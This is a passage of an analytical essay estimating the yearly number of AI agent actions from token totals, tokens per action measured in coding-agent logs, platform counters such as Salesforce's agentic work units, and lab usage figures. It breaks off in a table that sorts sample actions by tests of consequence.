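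Revenue offers a rough check on what OpenAI's total includes. In March 2026 OpenAI's API was processing about 657 trillion tokens a month, and the whole company was earning $2 billion a month. Even if all of that revenue had come from the API, the average price would have been about $3 per million tokens, and consumers brought in more than half of the revenue. CGTN lists $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, a flagship model that OpenAI released soon afterwards. Most API tokens must therefore have sold well below flagship prices. OpenAI's count may include a lot of cheap cached input, customers may prefer cheaper models, or both.

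The same check shows that most of China's reported 500 trillion tokens a day cannot be sales at the average price. CAICT puts this year's average price at 13.46 yuan, presumably per million tokens, though Global Times does not give the unit. At that price, the tokens would cost about 2.5 trillion yuan a year, or roughly $370 billion. That is about fifteen times OpenAI's annualized revenue of $24 billion in March, and China's AI companies are not earning that much. The total probably includes free chat, companies' use of models in their own apps, and cached input.

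Models also convert images, sound and video into tokens, and The Decoder notes that Google does not report these separately. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst quoted by Global Times, said that producing a short drama with AI can take far more tokens than drafting an article. A video generator can use a very large number of tokens on one clip without taking any action in the sense used here. ByteDance's total is a particularly poor guide to the number of tool calls because its business includes a lot of video.

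Models also divide the same text into tokens differently. According to CGTN, Chinese text takes 11% to 64% more tokens than English on Claude and GPT models, but fewer than English on the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. A trillion tokens in China and a trillion in the United States therefore aren't exactly the same amount of text, though this error is small compared with the one from caching.

### Effort or use?

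The Decoder mainly objects that Google's number measures computing effort and is a poor guide to how much people use the products. The Decoder attributes the growth in 2025 to reasoning models, which generate long internal reasoning before they answer. It cites an analysis that found Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version.

Google's token total grew by a factor of 2.7 between May and October 2025. If about one request in nine had moved to a model that uses 17 times as many tokens, the total would have grown that much even with no increase in the number of requests. Google has not published the actual proportion.

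Use also grew over the following months. Pichai reported that daily requests to the Gemini app rose more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026, while Google's total token volume rose 6.7 times. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that token growth comes mostly from models thinking longer, although the app is only one of Google's products and tokens per request may have changed in others.

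The objection matters less for estimating actions than it first appears. In the counting chain's example, 500 trillion tokens at 10,000 per action made 50 billion actions. If longer reasoning doubles both figures, the result is still 50 billion. But updating the total while keeping an old figure for tokens per action would double the estimate, even though agents were doing the same work.

The part of The Decoder's argument that still holds is therefore a reason to update tokens per action along with the total, and to take both from a similar mix of models.

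### Counting each token once

Several companies can count the same token. Suppose a developer sends a million tokens through OpenRouter to one of Google's models. OpenRouter counts them, Google counts them as API traffic, and Google's total for all products presumably includes them again. An analyst who adds the three figures gets three million tokens, although the model processed only one million.

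Counting tokens only where the model runs avoids double counting when several companies handle or bill for the same request. The sum therefore excludes OpenRouter, because the companies that host the models have already counted its traffic, or should have. It uses Google's total for all products without adding the API figure, and it excludes ByteDance because China's national total already includes it.

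Token totals from large cloud companies may overlap with those from model developers. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, so anyone who adds a Microsoft total needs to know whether OpenAI's API figure already includes those calls. The same problem arises with Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models. A reseller's total is still useful by itself, for example to track growth, but adding it to the developer's total requires at least one of the two companies to define what its total includes.

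A national total will itself count some tokens twice if the statisticians collect figures from both model developers and the clouds that resell their models. The total also depends on whether "China" means Chinese users, Chinese companies' models or data centers in China. OpenRouter customers around the world use DeepSeek's models, and under the second definition China's total would include their traffic even when the model runs on an American server.

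### A rough daily sum

Three figures have little obvious overlap: China's total for June 2026, Google's for May and OpenAI's API for the end of March. In trillions of tokens a day, they add up to

**500 + 105 + 22 ≈ 630**

The dates differ by up to three months. Projecting Google's and OpenAI's figures to June at their recent growth rates adds only about 25 trillion tokens, or 4%, to the total.

China makes up 80% of the sum. Replacing CAICT's 500 trillion with the official March figure of 140 trillion lowers the sum to about 270 trillion a day. Of the other possible corrections to the three figures, only the treatment of cached tokens might have a comparable effect.

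The sum leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic, Microsoft's own products, Meta, xAI and open-weight models that organisations outside China run on their own hardware. ChatGPT's volume alone could be large. Still, if all the missing sources outside China processed as many tokens as Google and OpenAI's API combined, the sum would rise by only 127 trillion a day, or a fifth. The same addition would raise the lower starting point of 270 trillion by nearly half.

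Counting errors could also make the sum too high. China's total may count resold tokens twice. All three figures may consist largely of cached input, which is not an error as long as tokens per action include it too. Video tokens would inflate the number of actions unless the agentic share excludes them.

At 630 trillion a day, models process about 230 quadrillion tokens a year (2.3 × 10¹⁷), and at 270 trillion about 97 quadrillion. These are annual rates as of mid-2026. The total for the calendar year will be higher, because growth adds more in the second half than it takes away in the first. If usage grows at a constant yearly factor *g*, the calendar-year total is the mid-year rate multiplied by

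(√*g* − 1/√*g*) / ln *g*

With fivefold exponential growth over the year, the average rate is 11% higher than the mid-year rate. With the sixteenfold growth that CAICT's figures imply, it is 35% higher. Google's API traffic rose by about two-thirds between May and late October.

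## Turning tokens into actions

Converting 630 trillion tokens a day into a number of actions requires the next two inputs in the counting chain, the agentic share and the number of tokens per action. Researchers have measured tokens per action for coding agents, but nobody has measured the agentic share across the industry.

### Why longer tasks use more tokens per action

Because the agent's program sends the whole history again each time, a first prompt of *P* tokens that grows by *g* at every call reaches *P* + (*n* − 1)*g* at the *n*th call. The numbers from 0 to *n* − 1 add up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which gives the total input used earlier for the refund:

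*nP + g · n(n − 1) / 2*

If every model call leads to one action, the average per action is

*P + g(n − 1) / 2*

The average rises in a straight line with the number of calls, so in a long task the total grows almost with the square of that number. With a first prompt of 15,000 tokens and 1,500 more at each call, the formulas give:

| Actions | Total input tokens | Input per action | Input per action, counting each text once |
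|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 million | 21,750 | 2,850 |
| 50 | 2.59 million | 51,750 | 1,770 |
| 100 | 8.93 million | 89,250 | 1,635 |
| 200 | 32.85 million | 164,250 | 1,568 |

The figure of 1,500 tokens is close to what real agents add to their context per tool call. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) uses the logs of 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The context grew at nearly every model call, by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. Growth per tool call was about 1,700 tokens in Claude Code but only about 1,400 in Codex, because Codex often makes more than one tool call at a time.

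In the formula, *n* must be the number of calls since the history was last empty, which may be long before the current task began. In TraceLab, a request led to 10.8 tool calls on average, but a session averaged 101, and each request's history includes the earlier requests in the session. With the numbers above, a ten-call task uses about 22,000 tokens per action at the start of a session and about 157,000 after 90 earlier calls.

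### What caching changes

Zhu and colleagues list cached input for GPT-5.5 at $0.50 per million tokens and new input at $5. At those prices, the input for the 50-action task costs $12.94 without caching and $1.69 if the cache never misses. A provider that counts all input reports 2.59 million tokens either way.

In TraceLab, 95.7% of input came from the cache. At list prices, the whole trace would have cost about $40,400, or 9 cents per tool call and 73 cents per million tokens. Agent traffic with a lot of cached input would therefore be consistent with OpenAI's low API revenue, which was at most about $1.50 per million tokens in March 2026.

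Agents log input tokens differently. Claude Code's "input tokens" field excludes cached tokens, while Codex's total includes them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of four coding agents on bug repair, reports that Codex used 115 times as much input per bug as Claude Code. But the Claude Code figure counts only new input, and cache reads made up 96% of that agent's total.

It is better to count all input tokens than to leave out cached ones everywhere. Leaving them out would make the counts comparable, but the counts would then depend on how long people pause between calls. *TokTier* (2026), which reanalyses the TraceLab data, shows that the cached share of a call's input averages 96% when the previous call was less than a minute earlier and 17% when it was more than an hour earlier. After a long break, the agent has to process most of its history again, which raises the uncached count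 without adding an action.

### Measured tokens per action

The developers in TraceLab used 54.90 billion input tokens and 0.19 billion output tokens for 432,510 tool calls, or about 127,000 tokens per action. Excluding cache reads, the figure is about 5,800. Claude Code used about 201,000 tokens per action and Codex about 91,000, partly because Claude's longest contexts exceeded 900,000 tokens while Codex's reached only about 231,000.

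These developers used the agents for research on computer systems, so they may not be typical, but their number of actions does not look unusual. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, contains 2 million tool calls, or about 111 per session. It averages 8.7 calls per user prompt, compared with 10.8 per request in TraceLab.

A few very long sessions account for much of TraceLab's volume. The median session has 25 tool calls, and one in a hundred has more than about 1,400. The ratio for a typical session would therefore be much lower than 127,000, but an analyst converting a total number of tokens into actions needs the ratio of the totals.

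Benchmarks give lower figures because each task starts with an empty history. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tests coding agents on the logic of computer games. Its averages for six combinations of model and agent program imply 57,000 to 104,000 tokens per turn. A turn here is presumably one model call.

The number of tokens an agent uses also varies between runs of the same task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real programming problems. On average, the run that used the most tokens on a problem used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. This variation averages out over billions of tasks, but differences between types of agent do not, and there is much less data on agents that don't write code.

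The best data on those comes from Microsoft. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 million model calls by Deep Research, an agent that answers questions by searching company data. The median context was 9,764 tokens at the first call, 41,045 at the eleventh and 68,118 at the thirtieth.

The lowest figure for programming comes from OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of over 100 trillion tokens that passed through the platform, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. The records showed the size and timing of requests but not their text. The average prompt was just over 6,000 tokens, while programming prompts routinely exceeded 20,000. Many of the programming prompts may have come from people asking about code rather than from agents.

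| Source | Traffic | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Developers' daily use of Claude Code and Codex | 127,000 per tool call |
| *GameLogicBench* | Coding agents on isolated test tasks | 57,000 to 104,000 per model call |
| Arya and colleagues | Company research agent | Median context of 10,000 at the first call, 68,000 at the thirtieth |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Programming requests on OpenRouter | Often over 20,000 per request |

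Averaging such figures by share of tokens overstates the tokens per action for a mixed population. Suppose coding agents use 70% of all agents' tokens at 127,000 per action, and other agents use 30% at 25,000, a guess based on Microsoft's early calls. The weighted average is 96,400 tokens per action. But of every 100 billion tokens, coding agents use 70 billion to take about 550,000 actions and the others use 30 billion to take 1.2 million, so the correct ratio is about 57,000 tokens per action.

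That is close to the 52,000 from the 50-action task, so 52,000 can stay as the central value, with a reasonable range of 20,000 to 127,000. The biggest gap in the evidence is the ratio for agents that do short, routine jobs, because they could take most of the actions.

### How much of the traffic comes from agents

OpenRouter's data offers several proxies for the share of tokens used by agents. Aubakirova and colleagues plot the share of tokens from requests that ended in a tool call, but give no exact figure. Even an exact figure would be too low, because the last call in each agent loop ends in a message instead of a tool call. Programming's share of tokens is a rougher proxy. It grew from about 11% in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year, according to a classifier applied to the first 1,000 characters of about one prompt in 400. This share includes people chatting about code and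 excludes agents that do other work. Reasoning models' share of tokens also passed 50%, but people use those models for ordinary questions too.

Agents can account for most token use even if they are a tiny share of conversations. Bai and colleagues found that an agentic coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. At that ratio, agents would use half of all tokens if one conversation in 1,200 were an agent task. The chats came from a 2023 dataset, and today's are probably longer. But even if an agent task used only 30 times as many tokens as a chat, agents would use half of all tokens if one conversation in 31 were an agent task.

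OpenRouter serves developers, so its shares don't carry over to Google Search or Doubao. An analyst can instead assign a share to each part of the daily sum:

- OpenAI's API and Google's model APIs process about 49 trillion tokens a day. If 60% of this is agentic, agents consume 29 trillion.
- Google's other products process about 78 trillion. If 10% is agentic, that adds 8 trillion.
- China processes 500 trillion. Shares of 30%, 50% and 70% would add 150, 250 and 350 trillion.

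The worldwide share is then 30%, 46% or 62%, depending almost entirely on the assumption about China. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) links the growth in China's token calls to agents but doesn't give the agents' share. The central value of 50% is therefore a judgement, with 30% and 70% as reasonable limits.

### DeepSeek Harness as a check

Harness, DeepSeek's open-source agent application, is one of the few products with both a token count and a user count. The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users* reports 92 trillion tokens a day, or about 60 million per user. At 52,000 tokens per action, that would be about 1,150 actions per user per day. Both counts cover DeepSeek's official API, according to Exame's *DeepSeek Harness chega a 1,54 milhão de usuários por dia* (2026), so the per-user average at least uses tokens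 and users from the same service.

TraceLab's agents spent 2,783 hours generating text and running tools, or about 23 seconds per tool call. At that speed, 1,150 actions would take 7.4 agent-hours. Harness mainly reads files, changes code and runs tests, so the coding ratio of 127,000 may suit it better. That ratio gives about 470 actions, which would take 3 agent-hours.

A developer could easily reach either figure, but both are high as averages over 1.54 million people. The TraceLab developers averaged about 5 million tokens per calendar day. Even if they used agents on only one day in four, they averaged about 21 million per active day, roughly a third of the Harness figure. The number of Harness users had also grown almost sixfold in five weeks, and many newcomers were probably only trying it out, which would lower the average. A minority of users probably run agents for many hours or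 several at once, and some "users" may be company accounts running many agents.

Harness users are unlikely to be typical of Chinese agent users either. Global Times reports that Tencent's WorkBuddy had 32 million monthly users in September and that three rival products together had about 20 million. If a tenth of these people were active on a given day and used 60 million tokens each, they would use about 310 trillion tokens a day, more than half of China's reported total for June.

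DeepSeek's count of 92 trillion tokens almost certainly includes cached input. If it didn't, TraceLab's ratio of 5,800 tokens per action would apply, and the average user would need more than 10,000 actions and about 66 agent-hours every day. If other Chinese companies count the same way, the national total also includes cached tokens, and the right ratio to use with it is one that includes them too.

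### A first total

With half of the tokens agentic and 52,000 tokens per action, the conversion is

**630 trillion × 0.5 ÷ 52,000 ≈ 6.1 billion actions a day**

or about 2.2 trillion a year. This table gives the yearly number, in trillions, for other values:

| Agentic share | 20,000 tokens per action | 52,000 | 100,000 | 127,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
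| 70% | 8.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

If China's official figure of 140 trillion tokens a day is right, rather than CAICT's 500 trillion, every number in the table falls by 57% and the central estimate becomes about 950 billion actions a year. Across both token figures, the estimates range from about 230 billion to 8 trillion actions a year, a 35-fold difference.

The corners of the table are less likely than the middle because the agentic share of tokens and the number of tokens per action tend to rise and fall together. Long coding sessions raise both. Agents would have to do an enormous number of short tasks to consume 70% of all tokens at only 20,000 per action.

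### Why the ratio drifts

Longer tasks use more tokens per action, as the formula shows, but trimming the history reduces the number. If a program cuts the context back to 15,000 tokens after every 25 calls, a 100-action task uses 3.3 million tokens instead of 8.93 million, or 33,000 per action instead of 89,000.

Agents already trim their context, but how often varies by product. Zhu and colleagues found that programs had summarised a nearly full context at least once in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions. Arya and colleagues found that the context shrank at least once in 90.9% of Deep Research sessions with more than one call, and that the median reduction removed more than three quarters of it. Some of these reductions may have come from switching models rather than trimming.

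Subagents, to which a main agent delegates parts of a task, have a similar effect because each starts with a short history. If ten subagents make ten calls each, starting from 15,000 tokens, they use about 22,000 tokens per action. The main agent's own calls add to this. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) measured an open-source research agent that spreads its work over many short contexts. The agent made 39.5 model calls per task, but at most 20% of its input could come from a cache, far below TraceLab's 95.7%.

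Making several tool calls at once also lowers the ratio, because the model reads the history only once for all of them. TraceLab's agents averaged 1.2 tool calls per model call, and Zhu and colleagues recommend raising that number to cut costs. Some model calls lead to no action. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), an analysis of three deployed agents, found that extra model calls made by the agents' control software had become a major cost.

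Reasoning tokens matter less for agents than for chat, unless the program keeps them in the history. In TraceLab, all output, including reasoning, was 0.34% of tokens. Ten times as much output would raise tokens per action by about 3% if the program discarded the extra text. If the program kept it all, each call would add about 6,200 tokens to the history instead of 1,500, and a 100-action task would use 3.6 times as many tokens.

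### Token prices and task prices

Falling token prices can give the impression that agents must be completing far more tasks for the same money. But the price that matters to a customer is

**cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate**

The number of tokens used per attempt varies widely. On *GameLogicBench*, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code used an average of 5.48 million tokens per task, and GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex used 0.56 million. If the first agent's tokens cost $0.50 per million and the second's cost $2 (both prices are invented), an attempt would cost $2.74 with the first and $1.12 with the second. Even if the first succeeded 80% of the time and the second 60%, a completed task would still cost more with the first, at about $3.43 compared with $1.87.

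Using more tokens doesn't reliably produce better results either. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens of the eight models and had the lowest accuracy. The differences in token use persisted on the 230 problems that all eight models solved, so they weren't due to some models solving harder problems. Agents reopened and re-edited the same files more often in runs that used more tokens.

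Token use can therefore rise without any increase in completed tasks, while the number of actions may rise, but by less than token use. On *GameLogicBench*, Claude Opus 5 used almost ten times as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Terra but took only 5.6 times as many turns.

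## Counting agent activity directly from logs and platforms

The token figures give a range of about 230 billion to 8 trillion actions a year, with a central estimate of 2.2 trillion. Some companies also count what agents do on their own systems. Each count covers only a small part of the total, but it sets a minimum for the total. If one platform had logged 300 billion actions in a year, for example, the bottom of the range would be too low.

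A count gives a lower bound on agent actions only if each item in it represents at least one action. Action counts can also overlap, as token counts can. When a coding agent built on an OpenAI model updates a customer record in Salesforce, OpenAI and Salesforce may both log the same call.

### Counters on business platforms

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, publishes a quarterly count of agentic work units. *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines the unit as one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent, but also counts a processed prompt, a completed chain of reasoning or a tool call as a unit. Constellation Research's *Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit* (2026) gives different examples, such as decisions, updated records and triggered workflows. Only a tool call is an action in the sense used here. The refund in the online shop, with three turns and seven tool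 calls, could count as one unit, seven, or ten or more.

The series began when Salesforce (2026) introduced the unit in its results for the quarter to January.

| Quarter to the end of | Units in the quarter | Units to date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | about 0.8 billion (from the next quarter's growth rate) | 2.4 billion |
| April 2026 | 1.6 billion | 3.8 billion |
| July 2026 | 3.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
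| October 2026 | 7.2 billion | 15.2 billion |

For the quarter to July, Salesforce (2026) reports 97% growth over the previous quarter. Salesforce (2026) notes that the October figure includes two newly added agent products, Fin and Qualified, so the apparent even faster growth that quarter is not directly comparable. July's running total plus the October quarter comes to 14.2 billion, a billion less than the reported total, probably because Salesforce also added work that these products had done earlier. The same sum for April exceeds the reported total by 0.2 billion, which is too much for rounding to explain.

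At the October quarter's pace, Salesforce's agents complete about 29 billion units a year, or 1.3% of the central estimate of all actions. If only half of these units are tool calls, the lower bound is about 14 billion.

Workday (2026), whose software handles companies' staff records and finances, reports 1.7 billion "AI actions" in the year to January 2026. That is an average of about 400 a day for each of its roughly 11,500 customers. An "AI action" might be a change to an employee's record or only a drafted summary, so some may not be tool calls.

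ServiceNow (2026), which sells software for running IT and support desks, reports that its customers' use of agents in production was more than 13 times as high in the first nine months of 2026 as a year earlier. Without a starting level, this figure can't raise a lower bound on the number of agent actions, but it is useful for checking growth rates.

Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reports that Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing and securing companies' agents, has over 50 million agents, up 30% in a quarter. At the pace of the agents in TraceLab, the developer logs used earlier, 50 million agents running nonstop all year would take about 68 trillion actions, about 30 times the central estimate. Most of them are therefore probably idle most of the time. Even if they took all of the estimated 6.1 billion actions a day, each would average only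 about 120 actions a day, or about 47 minutes of work.

### Users and hours of coding agents

Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) reports that a fifth of Codex's users in early June were knowledge workers, who mainly use it to make documents such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. A weekly active user may have used the product for five minutes or forty hours, so estimating actions from a user count also requires a figure for hours of use.

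Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides one for a rival product: Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If Codex users did the same, they would spend

**5 million × 20 × 52 = 5.2 billion hours a year**

These are hours of use, though, not agent-hours. The agent may be idle while the user reads a result or types the next request. If all of TraceLab's developers took part for the full period of roughly ten months, each averaged less than two agent-hours a week, under a tenth of Anthropic's 20 hours of use.

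The error can also go the other way, because one person can run several agents at once or leave them working overnight. *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for its own research staff, who in mid-August logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human workday, with the typical researcher running four agents in parallel. If an agent-workday is also eight hours, the agents worked 3.1 hours for each hour of human work.

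The table below applies three ratios to the 5.2 billion hours. It uses TraceLab's average of 155 tool calls per agent-hour and its 91,000 tokens per action for Codex.

| Agent-hours per hour of use | Agent-hours a year | Actions a year | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, close to TraceLab | 0.5 billion | 81 billion | 20 trillion |
| 0.5 | 2.6 billion | 400 billion | 100 trillion |
| 3.1, as for OpenAI's researchers | 16 billion | 2.5 trillion | 620 trillion |

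Token counts help rule out some of these results. At the highest ratio, Codex alone would need about as many tokens as the worldwide total of 630 trillion a day, so ordinary users can't be running agents the way OpenAI's researchers do. The middle ratio would require more than four times as many tokens as OpenAI's entire API processed in March, which is conceivable because the API figure may leave out people who use Codex through a ChatGPT subscription. The lowest ratio is the easiest to believe, though it would still require almost as many tokens as the entire API processed.

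Another way to estimate actions is to start from the number of sessions. In a typical Claude Code session, the user sends about four prompts and each leads to around 10 actions, for a total of about 40. *SWE-chat* and TraceLab have similar numbers of actions per prompt, but a few very long sessions raise their averages to more than 100 actions per session, so multiplying the number of sessions by 40 would probably miss more than half of the actions.

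Actions per prompt also depend on the user's expertise. Anthropic found that agents took about five actions per prompt in typical sessions with novices and 12 in typical sessions with experts. If a product attracts many beginners, its user count will grow faster than its agents' activity.

Anthropic's sample can't provide the total number of users or sessions. It contains about 1.7 sessions per person over seven months, far too few for people who average 20 hours a week, so most of their sessions must be missing from it. The study also excludes non-interactive use, such as agents started by other programs, which Anthropic describes as "a substantial share of activity".

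Some of this work leaves public traces on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the credits customers spend on GitHub's agentic features also more than doubled. Both figures measure growth rather than the number of commits or pull requests that agents produce.

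Such a count would give a reliable but low minimum. If agents opened 10 million pull requests a year, they took at least 10 million actions, but if each pull request took 100 actions, the total would be a billion. The count would also miss work that never reached a pull request and work that developers submitted under their own names without mentioning an agent. It would miss private projects too, unless GitHub did the counting.

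### Traces on the network

Agents also leave traces on the websites and services they use, but so does a lot of older software. Bots make 57.5% of requests for web pages, according to *Machine Economy Rising* (Yang, 2026), an analysis for the market-data company PitchBook. Search engines have used bots to index the web for decades, and other companies use them to compare prices or check that a site is still working. Most of these programs follow fixed rules. The crawlers that collect text for training AI models are newer, but they generally aren't agents either, since no language model decides which page to open next.

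Yang also reports that browser-based agents account for about 71% of observed agentic traffic. This percentage measures how agents reach websites, not what share of web traffic they cause. If agents made 1% of bot requests, they would account for 0.6% of all page requests. If they made 20%, they would account for 11.5%.

Website logs can undercount agents, because an agent that controls an ordinary browser without identifying itself may look like a person. Page requests also aren't a direct count of actions, because an agent can click several times on a page without requesting a new one, and an agent that works through an API may never request a page.

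Counts of API calls to business software also include traffic that doesn't come from agents. Yang reports that Salesforce processed almost a trillion API calls in the first quarter of 2026. Treating every call as an agent's action would imply about 4 trillion actions a year on one platform, nearly twice the central estimate for the world. But Salesforce counted only 1.6 billion work units in the quarter to April, or about one for every 600 API calls. Companies have long used APIs to copy records between systems automatically, and this copying probably makes up most of the traffic.

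Calls through the Model Context Protocol are a better guide, because that standard is meant for agents. *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’* (Millward, 2026) reports that Salesforce's chief executive said in August that agents' use of its applications through the protocol and command lines had risen sixfold. Weekly calls through the protocol alone grew more than sixfold in the next quarter.

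If the August figure also covered a single quarter, these calls grew roughly 36-fold in half a year, while work units grew 4.5-fold. Some of the difference may arise because the calls started from a low base. The difference may also mean that Salesforce's counter leaves out much of what other companies' agents do in its software, in which case the 29 billion units cover a shrinking share of agents' activity there.

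Payments would be especially useful to count, since each one is a clear action with an amount and a recipient. The closest figure in Yang's analysis comes from the payments company Stripe, which reports that agents make 70% of the API requests sent through its command-line tool. Developers use that tool to build and test software, so the figure doesn't show how many of Stripe's payments agents make.

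A count of agents' payments would also miss purchases that an agent prepared and a person completed. Yang finds that agents typically get stuck at three points: when information isn't machine-readable, when they lack credentials, and when a payment needs a person. An agent might compare twenty suppliers, fill in an order and then pass it to an employee to pay. The payment would count as the employee's, although the agent had taken dozens of actions.

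### Use inside the laboratories

AI companies are heavy users of their own agents, and figures for paying customers may leave this use out. If a company reports the number of agents running at one time, converting it to agent-hours is simple. Suppose a laboratory keeps 30,000 agents running all year:

**30,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ 263 million agent-hours**

At TraceLab's pace, these agents would take about 41 billion actions a year, or nearly 2% of the central estimate. This assumes that 30,000 agents are always running. If 30,000 is the peak and the average, including nights and weekends, is 10,000, the total would be about 14 billion.

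OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher means that each researcher's agents run for about 25 hours per human workday. At TraceLab's pace, they would take about 3,900 actions in that time. Spending data suggest a higher number. Tunguz reports that the median researcher used over $600 of inference a day in mid-August, and TraceLab's tool calls cost about 9 cents each at list prices, so that sum would pay for about 6,700 of them. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is reasonably close given that OpenAI may value its own inference differently and that one estimate uses an average and the other a median.

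Either number is far above the 470 to 1,150 actions a day estimated earlier for users of DeepSeek Harness. But a laboratory has few researchers. If ten thousand people used agents as much as OpenAI's researchers do, for 250 days a year, they would account for about 10 billion actions, less than 0.5% of the central estimate.

These figures also go out of date quickly. The median researcher's inference cost $14 a day in late March and rose about 40-fold in under five months. Heavy users spent far more than the median, with a researcher at the 90th percentile spending more than $7,000 a day. At TraceLab's average cost of about $14.50 per agent-hour, that would pay for 20 agents running around the clock.

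Tunguz notes that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The agents' actions in these tasks belong in a count of exposure, but counting the agent-hours as hours of human work would overstate what the agents achieved alone.

### From one platform to the whole

Salesforce's units, Workday's AI actions and the lowest Codex estimate add up to about 110 billion a year. That is roughly half the low end of the token range, so the sum is consistent with the range but doesn't narrow it. More than two thirds of the sum comes from the Codex figure, which is an estimate and not a direct count.

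To get from a partial count to a total, an analyst can divide it by the platform's share of some larger quantity:

**total actions = platform's actions ÷ platform's share of all agents' tokens**

If a platform processes 1% of agents' tokens and its agents take 20 billion actions a year, the estimate for the world is 2 trillion actions a year. The platform's share is its agent tokens divided by the world's, so this calculation is equivalent to dividing the world's agent tokens by the platform's tokens per action. It repeats the token estimate with a different ratio of tokens to actions, and any error in the world's token total carries over.

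The estimate depends heavily on which platform's data is used. In its results to January, Salesforce reported 19 trillion tokens and 2.4 billion units, or about 7,900 tokens per unit. If agents worldwide consume 115 quadrillion tokens a year (half of the estimated total), that ratio implies 14.5 trillion units. TraceLab's ratio of 127,000 tokens per action implies 0.9 trillion actions, a sixteenth as many. Salesforce's ratio gives a higher count partly because prompts and chains of reasoning can count as units, and partly because looking up a customer takes much less text than working through a large program.

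Revenue can replace tokens in the formula. In July, Agentforce, Salesforce's agent business, had annual recurring revenue of over $1.5 billion and was completing units at a rate of 12.8 billion a year, which is about 12 cents of revenue per unit. Yang estimates that customers will spend $80 billion to $100 billion in 2026 on AI models and other services that agents need to run. At that rate, the midpoint of $90 billion would pay for about 770 billion units.

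The same platform thus yields an estimate of 14.5 trillion units from its tokens and 770 billion from its revenue. Salesforce earns roughly $15 per million tokens, while a million of TraceLab's tokens cost 73 cents at list prices, because Salesforce's customers pay for software and access to their records as well as for the model. Revenue per unit is also unstable. It fell from about 26 cents in January to less than half that by July, even though Salesforce had by then widened its revenue figure to include more products.

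TraceLab gives more consistent results. At 9 cents per tool call, $90 billion would pay for about a trillion actions, close to the 0.9 trillion estimated from tokens. But this agreement is partly luck, because about 80% of the tokens in the worldwide sum are Chinese, while Yang's spending estimate starts mainly from the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate also includes spending on software other than models and leaves out unpaid use.

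Scaling up from a few customers is even riskier, because AI use varies so much between firms. Yang cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that the top 1% of American firms spent $4,883 per employee on AI in June 2026, while the median firm spent $10.70. If all firms were the same size, the top 1% would add about $49 per employee to the overall average, more than four times what the median firm spends. An estimate based on a typical firm would miss most of the activity, and one based on a leading firm could be tens of times too high.

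Token use also varies widely among Google's customers. In the year to spring 2026, 330 customers each processed more than a trillion tokens, and 35 reached 10 trillion. Together, these customers processed at least 645 trillion tokens. A sample of Google's traffic could easily look very different depending on how many of these customers it included.

Scaling each kind of agent separately is safer. Suppose coding agents use 90% of all agent tokens, at TraceLab's ratio of tokens to actions, and business agents use the other 10%, at Salesforce's ratio. Of every 100 billion tokens, coding agents use 90 billion for about 710,000 actions, and business agents use 10 billion for about 1.26 million. The combined ratio is about 51,000 tokens per action, almost the same as the central value of 52,000.

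If business agents instead consume 30% of the tokens, the ratio falls to about 23,000 and the world total rises to 5 trillion actions a year, 87% of them by business agents. Counting only half of Salesforce's units as tool calls brings the total back down to 2.8 trillion.

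## Separating consequential actions from the rest

The last input in the counting chain is the share of actions that are consequential. In the online shop's refund, one action in seven was consequential, while on Anthropic's API about one tool call in 125 appeared irreversible. Much of the gap comes from the type of work, since a shop assistant exists to change orders. But the share also depends on what an analyst counts as consequential and on who or what labels the actions.

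### Ten actions, five tests

So far, an action has counted as consequential if it is hard or impossible to undo. An analyst could instead ask whether it affects people outside the company, moves more than a certain amount of money, changes a live system or runs without human review. The table applies each test to ten sample actions, using $500 as the money threshold.

| Action | Costly or impossible to undo | Affects outsiders | Moves over $500 | Changes a live system | No human review |
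|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a customer's order history | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Edits a file in its own copy of a project | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Corrects a job title in the staff directory | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds $989.70 after the customer agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
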